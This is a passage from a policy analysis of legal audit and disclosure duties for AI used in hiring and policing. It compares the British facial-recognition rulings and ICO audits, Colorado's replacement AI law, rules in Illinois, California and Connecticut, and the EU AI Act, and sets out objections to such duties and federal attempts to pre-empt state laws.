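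*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security document outlines plans to give local police facial recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. This could weaken local rules that rely on control over what the police buy, because the city would have no purchase to refuse. The rules would have to cover any use of the technology, whoever owns it, and someone would need access to the app's search history to check compliance.

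### British police: courts and a national regulator

British forces make heavy use of live facial recognition, scanning people in the street much as shops scan their customers. They do so under general law on privacy, data protection and equality, and the Court of Appeal showed in 2020 that such law can bite. Ed Bridges, whom South Wales Police had probably scanned while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest, won his case on three grounds:

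- The force's rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- Its assessment of the effect on people's data protection rights was deficient.
- It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The third ground is the most relevant to other deployers. The vendor had kept details of the software's training data confidential. The court understood why, but held that the vendor's confidentiality did not relieve the police of their own duty to check. That duty came from a general equality law for public bodies that does not mention AI.

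South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The laboratory reported in 2023 that the software showed no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups when police set the required similarity score at 0.6 or higher. At lower settings, it was more likely to misidentify Black people. The forces learned which setting to use, as well as whether the product was acceptable. These results apply only to the software version and conditions the laboratory tested. Commissioning the tests was a change in conduct that the ruling probably helped bring about, though campaigners had been demanding such tests for years.

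The court did not object to live facial recognition itself, and forces could continue using it if they rewrote their rules. Parliament had still not passed a statute specifically for the technology when the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, opened a consultation on a legal framework in December 2025. In *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards* (2026), Fraser Sampson, a former British commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, argues that as police become able to do more with the technology, they will have to give the public more assurance about what they are not doing with it. He addresses this argument to the bodies that already supervise police forces, which would not need to wait for Parliament to act.

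The ICO has also been auditing police forces. Its audit of the Metropolitan Police, dated November 20, 2026, made 29 recommendations and gave the force a "reasonable" rating, the second highest of four. A force can receive many recommendations and still be rated well, much as New York's police largely complied with the POST Act but still received 17 recommendations. The rating reflects the auditors' confidence that a force has suitable data protection arrangements and follows them. It does not measure how likely the cameras are to mistake a Londoner for someone on a watchlist.

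The ICO has more power than New York's inspector general. Its audit recommendations are only advice, but it can also fine a police force or order it to change how it handles data or stop handling it. This is close to the approach Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, in which regulators try persuasion first and keep penalties in reserve. A follow-up that counts how many of the 29 recommendations the Metropolitan Police has carried out, and checks the count against the force's records, would be a fair test of whether the persuasion works.

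## The case for legal audit and disclosure duties, and the objections

Most of the known failures in how companies and police use AI came to light because somebody outside the organisation could demand its records, or spent months trying to get them. Supporters of legal duties want this scrutiny to be routine. Their argument has four steps:

1. People harmed by AI often cannot tell that anyone used it, so they do not complain, sue or go elsewhere.
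2. A disclosure duty makes the use visible. It is a legal requirement to tell the public, a regulator or the person affected that an organisation used AI, and how.
3. An audit duty makes the quality visible. It is a legal requirement to have somebody examine the system, usually someone independent of the deployer.
4. Enforcement attaches consequences to both, which gives deployers a reason to fix what the audit finds.

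A law that provides only one of these steps may achieve very little, even if the argument as a whole is sound. Suppose a faulty hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people. If one in ten learns about the tool, half of those can get evidence that it is faulty, and one in five of those with evidence obtains a remedy, ten people will get one. Telling all 1,000 about the tool would raise the number to 100. But if no regulator or court will act, nobody will get a remedy, however good the notices and the audit are.

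### Testing the steps

There is good evidence that companies and police often hide their use of AI. Rite Aid told its staff not to mention facial recognition, and Miami police disclosed face searches to only about one in 16 of the people they arrested after using them. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 failures from a public database of AI incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawyers had identified 456 of them, and internal monitoring had caught only 24. However, the database leaves out errors that companies found and quietly fixed, as well as errors that nobody noticed, so the figures don't show how many failures the public never hears about.

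Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the EU AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the others. The comparison is partly circular because they treated how an incident came to light as one of the signs of compliance. The duty also hadn't started to apply when most of the incidents happened. Both problems weaken the comparison as evidence for monitoring.

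Disclosure duties make more AI use visible, as happened with Britain's register once it became compulsory. They work less well where only users of AI must disclose, because silence can mean either that an organization doesn't use AI or that it is breaking the rule. This is how null compliance arose in New York. Some people can also do very little with a notice. A defendant's lawyer who learns of a face search can ask what else connects her client to the crime, but a job applicant who learns that software will rank her may only be able to withdraw.

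The argument is weakest on audits. Gujarat's experiment showed that honest audits are possible when the audited company does not control the auditor, but its inspectors were measuring smoke rather than AI systems. New York's published bias audits often could not have revealed bias. Auditors also have no agreed way to measure how well a recruiter or detective uses a tool, and problems often arise there.

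Detroit's experience gives some support for enforcement. Police there now run far fewer facial recognition searches under rules that a judge can enforce, although the aim was to prevent wrongful arrests. For organizations that use AI, there is much better evidence that enforcement changes paperwork and procedures than that it reduces harm.

### What legislators have enacted

Recent American laws mostly require disclosure but not audits. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems every year. It never took effect because the state replaced it weeks before it was due to start on June 30, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. It carries penalties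 of up to $20,000 per violation.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. A deployer must give notice before it uses a tool to influence such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the tool's part in it. That person can correct wrong data and ask for human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the tool, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than default to the tool's answer. The list does not include policing or ordinary shopping, so a detective's face search and a shop's watchlist both appear to fall outside the law.

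Colorado's threshold is much harder to avoid than New York City's. Colorado's law covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. New York City's law doesn't cover an employer that weighs a software score and an interview equally, but Colorado's would.

Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use zip codes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that the law covers nearly any employer with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year. As of June 16, the state had postponed its detailed rules on notices, so employers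 have had to notify people without official guidance on when or how. The law doesn't require an audit, but an employer that never tests its tool can't know whether it is breaking the ban.

California adopted two sets of rules in 2025. The state's Civil Rights Council, which writes its employment discrimination rules, requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. It also treats anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover larger businesses in several fields, including employment and lending. They require notice before use, an explanation on request and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out. Businesses were given until January 1, 2027 to comply. But the agency's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer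 can avoid them by having a recruiter who understands the score, considers other information and can change the decision. This gives employers a reason to provide real human review, but an employer that wrongly believes it already does can also treat itself as exempt. Many British employers had that mistaken belief when the ICO asked them.

The EU AI Act goes further than any of these, but its main duties on deployers have not taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, until an amending regulation, which Cooley dates to July 24, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. These include employment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

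Besides the safeguards in Article 26, such as human oversight and record keeping, the Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, then report the results to the regulator. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge credit or to price life and health insurance, so it covers a police force but not an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool. The Act also forbids police to make a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of a face match alone. Many American departments have promised to follow the same rule but have often broken it.

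### Objections and replies

*Small deployers cannot afford to comply.* Cost was one of the main complaints about Colorado's 2024 Act. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation with groups worried about the burden on companies, and reports that many people in the technology industry expected the Act to drive technology firms away from the state. The burden is heaviest on small organisations because an audit costs much the same whatever their size. A $20,000 audit costs $2 per applicant for an employer with 10,000 applicants and $200 per applicant for one with 100. The survey experiment on managers' plans suggests that small firms might respond by giving up a tool that worked well.

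Legislators can exempt small deployers from the expensive duties and keep the cheap ones, such as notices. Colorado's 2024 Act already excused many employers with fewer than 50 staff from its impact assessments. Legislators can also require the vendor to pay for one audit and share it with its customers. But an exemption leaves applicants to small firms with less protection, and a shared audit does not show how a particular employer uses the tool. Pooled results can also hide discrimination, as some of New York's may have done.

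*The rules will soon be out of date.* Ayres and Braithwaite made this point about detailed rules in fast-changing industries long before modern AI. A statute written for tools that score CVs may work poorly once employers use an AI agent that finds candidates, interviews them and writes rejection letters. Legislators may take years to correct a mistake, and companies meanwhile spend money complying with the old text.

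Supporters reply that a law can regulate the decision without specifying the technology. Illinois bans a discriminatory effect, whatever produced it, and Colorado's definition would cover an AI agent as well as a ranking program if it influenced who got the job. Colorado's attorney general can also update the details by regulation. But broad wording leaves more for the deployer to interpret, which is how employers in New York came to exempt themselves. Regulators can also be slow, as the postponed rules in Illinois show. Colorado and the EU both changed their best-known duties within weeks of the start date, which gives the objection some support.

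Burnat and Davidson raise the objection that audits will turn into paperwork, even though their model supports independent audit rights. Edelman's research on civil rights compliance is evidence for the objection. On this view, a bad audit is worse than none because it costs money, reassures people who should be worried, and gives the deployer a document to show a judge.

The usual reply is to stop deployers from choosing their own auditors and to recheck some of the audits, as Gujarat did. That would probably remove the worst abuses, such as audits of random numbers. It would do less to fix the lack of a standard for what an AI audit should measure. Regulators would also need enough qualified people to recheck audits, and New York's enforcement agency lacked that expertise.

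*Useful tools will arrive later.* If a disclosure law delays a face search that would have found a violent man, he may attack more people in the meantime, and nobody will connect their injuries with the law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, has tried to estimate the cost of delay. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

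About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it can't show what a notice to job applicants costs. Supporters of mandates add that slowing the adoption of an untested tool may be a benefit, but that is true only if the tool doesn't work, which nobody knows without testing it. Supporters also have no good estimate of the harm that audits prevent to compare with CCIA's figure.

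One objection is that every state will have different rules. CCIA, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. When Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, CCIA's Kyle Sepe warned of "a fragmented regulatory environment" and asked the governor for a veto, but the governor signed the law. An employer that recruits nationally now has to ask whether a score outweighs every other criterion (New York City), is more than a trivial factor (Colorado), or is a substantial factor (Connecticut, from October 2027). Illinois has not yet settled what its notices must contain.

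An employer could follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, as many companies do with privacy law. This works for notices, since one thorough notice can cover several states, but it works badly for audits, since few employers will want to publish bias ratios in states that don't require them. The Washington Legal Foundation advises employers to prepare separate notice packages for Illinois and Connecticut, which suggests that employers do have to duplicate work, though the lawyers who wrote this sell that kind of advice. A single federal rule would solve the problem, but opponents of state laws have often wanted to remove those laws before agreeing on a replacement.

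*Existing law is enough.* Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that governments should enforce existing civil rights, consumer protection and liability law before writing new rules for AI. The FTC stopped Rite Aid without an AI statute, a British court made police check their software for bias under a general equality law, and a federal judge has let a wrongful arrest case proceed under the US Constitution. General laws also don't need a definition of AI, so nobody can escape them by disputing how much a score influenced a decision.

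All three cases began only after someone had found out about the technology, and Rite Aid used it for eight years. Disclosure duties largely serve to make existing law work, by letting people know that they may have a claim. Colorado's statute fits this view, since it leaves existing rights in place and creates no new right to sue. But the reply supports disclosure much better than it supports compulsory audits. A rejected applicant who knows about the tool can ask a court to order the employer to hand over its data, which might provide better evidence than a published summary. The counterargument is that hardly anyone sues over one rejected application, and a case that reaches court takes years.

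### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI, but no statute that would do so had passed by the end of November 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then turned to measures that do not need Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets them out:

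- An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement. It would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 Act as overridden wherever it conflicts with federal regulation.

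EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws. No court has settled the point. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 Act, but the state replaced it before any court ruled. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in May that xAI's challenge could still delay the new law's January 2027 start. It is unclear how much the lawsuits influenced the rewrite, because Colorado businesses had been asking for one for years.

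The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, covers companies that train the most powerful AI models and would leave most rules for deployers in place. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, describes the July version. That version would stop states from adding their own rules for AI developers on catastrophic risk, external audits and incident reports. States could still regulate organisations that use AI and set conditions on what their own agencies buy. In November, Trahan proposed that stricter state laws on developers also survive, although the full text was not yet public. An earlier Senate Commerce Committee document went much further, listing Colorado's 2024 Act, which puts duties on deployers, among the laws that a federal override would cancel.

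Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). This makes a sweeping override less likely, but the lawsuits and the funding condition do not depend on Congress. A state legislator deciding whether to require audits still has to consider the risk of a federal lawsuit and lost broadband money.

### Five design choices

Laws with similar aims can work very differently depending on who has to do what. The table compares New York City's hiring law, Colorado's new law and the EU AI Act's duties on deployers.

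| Design choice | New York City | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | The employer, by judging how much weight the score carries | The deployer, though the attorney general may publish presumptions and examples | The vendor and deployer, using a list of high-risk uses |
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The employer or vendor | Nobody, as there is no audit | Nobody, though some deployers must assess their own use |
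| Where do the results appear? | On the employer's website | In notices to the people affected | With the regulator; public bodies also register their use, but police entries are not public |
| Who can investigate? | A city department | The attorney general | National regulators |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing under this law | An explanation and a chance of human review for the person rejected | The deployer must stop using a system it has reason to think endangers people's rights or safety, and tell the vendor and regulator |

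In all three, the deployer is the first to decide whether it has any duties. Regulators could remove much of the resulting uncertainty by requiring every large employer, including those that use no covered tool, to file a short statement. Someone at the company would have to sign it, and an inspector could check it. New York City already does this with its own agencies. Thousands of employers with nothing to report would have to file a form, so the duty makes more sense for firms above a certain size.

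The choice of auditor matters only if there is an audit, and both Colorado and Connecticut decided against requiring one. A legislature that wants audits can copy Gujarat's reforms. Under the FRONTIER Act, which is milder, the government would license verifiers for AI developers, but each of the largest developers would still hire its own. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Licensing keeps out incompetent verifiers, but it doesn't stop a developer from looking for a lenient one on the approved list.

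Having employers publish audits on their own sites costs the government little, but in New York it made the audits hard to find and easy to remove. A public register with dated entries would fix both problems at little cost. Police have to keep some details of an investigation secret, but they could still publish the number of searches and the error rate. The EU will hide the whole entry for police, which is more secrecy than they need.

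Colorado gave its attorney general sole power to enforce the law but little money to do so. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the office would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 830 hours a year. If a proper inspection took 40 hours, a part-time investigator doing only inspections could complete about 20 a year, and the office's other staff have other work. Illinois lets individuals bring discrimination claims themselves, which doesn't depend on a regulator's budget but does require people to know that AI was involved.

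Until 2030, Colorado's attorney general must also give most violators 60 days to correct a violation before he sues, if he thinks correction is possible. This helps an honest employer that misread the law, but it also makes waiting cheaper than complying for an employer that cares only about money. If the attorney general never contacts the employer, it saves the whole cost of complying, and if he does, it pays only what it should have spent anyway. He can skip the 60 days for a repeated or knowing violation, but he has to prove that the employer knew. From 2028 he must report how many cure periods he offered and how many companies missed them, so the public can see the results.

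The last and hardest choice is what should happen after a bad audit. If there are no consequences, a deployer can publish terrible results and keep using the tool, but a heavy automatic penalty gives it a reason not to test. A fixed pass mark, such as the four-fifths rule, also encourages employers to adjust a tool until it scores 0.81 and then stop. A better rule might require a deployer with a low result to investigate, then either stop using the tool or fix the cause and pass a second audit within a set time. It would reserve heavy penalties for deployers that refuse to test or hide the result. No American law described here works this way, so there is no evidence yet on whether deployers would use the process to improve their tools or treat it as a formality.

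### Between a promise and a statute

Governments can also demand safeguards without passing a general law, and the simplest way is to make them a condition of purchase. A city could refuse to buy report-writing software unless the vendor kept the first draft, or a face-matching program unless it logged every search. The vendor may then offer the feature to everyone, much as Axon began keeping drafts after California required it by law. States will probably keep this power whatever Congress does, since the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves it. Private employers can write similar terms, and Washington Legal Foundation recommends contracts that require vendors to help with audits and give notice of changes. But a small employer is unlikely to get such terms from a large vendor, and a buyer that cannot easily switch vendors probably cannot enforce them.

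Conditions in purchasing contracts also don't cover systems that agencies use without buying them. For example, federal agents signed up for free trials of face-search services, Milwaukee's police borrowed other agencies' systems, and New Orleans received alerts from a private group's cameras.

Grant conditions can reach police departments that a purchasing rule misses. A government that pays for officers or equipment can require the department to train its detectives and keep search logs, whoever owns the software. Departments that don't need the money can refuse it, and the funder has to check that the logs exist. A grant condition can just as easily discourage regulation, as the federal broadband condition does with state AI laws. A new administration can also drop conditions that the previous one imposed.

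Colorado's new law could make insurers more important. It divides fault for discrimination between vendor and deployer, and generally voids contract terms that would make one cover the other's share, but it lets both claim on insurance. An employer that can no longer pass its own liability to the vendor has more reason to buy insurance, and the insurer then has a reason to ask whether the employer tests its AI tools. But to reward careful employers with lower premiums, the insurer needs to know which safeguards reduce claims, and there have been few claims so far. It may instead charge everyone more or refuse to cover AI. Insurance would also do nothing about harms that never lead to a claim, which include most wrongful rejections.

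A safe harbour can also protect a deployer from some liability if it follows a recognised standard, which would reduce the fear of lawsuits that discourages testing. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, a company that found and fixed its own violation could defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the US government's standards agency. The 2026 law has no such provision, and complying with it is no defence to a claim under any other law.

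Connecticut gives employers less protection than a safe harbour would. A court or the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when it decides a discrimination claim, but the testing does not guarantee that the employer wins. This seems a sensible compromise, because the court can consider the quality of the test and what the employer did about the result. However, the employer has less certainty and may still decide that not testing is safer. Full protection would produce more testing, but if the standard covers only procedures, as Responsible Care's codes did, a company could qualify for it by documenting its procedures while using a tool that still discriminates.
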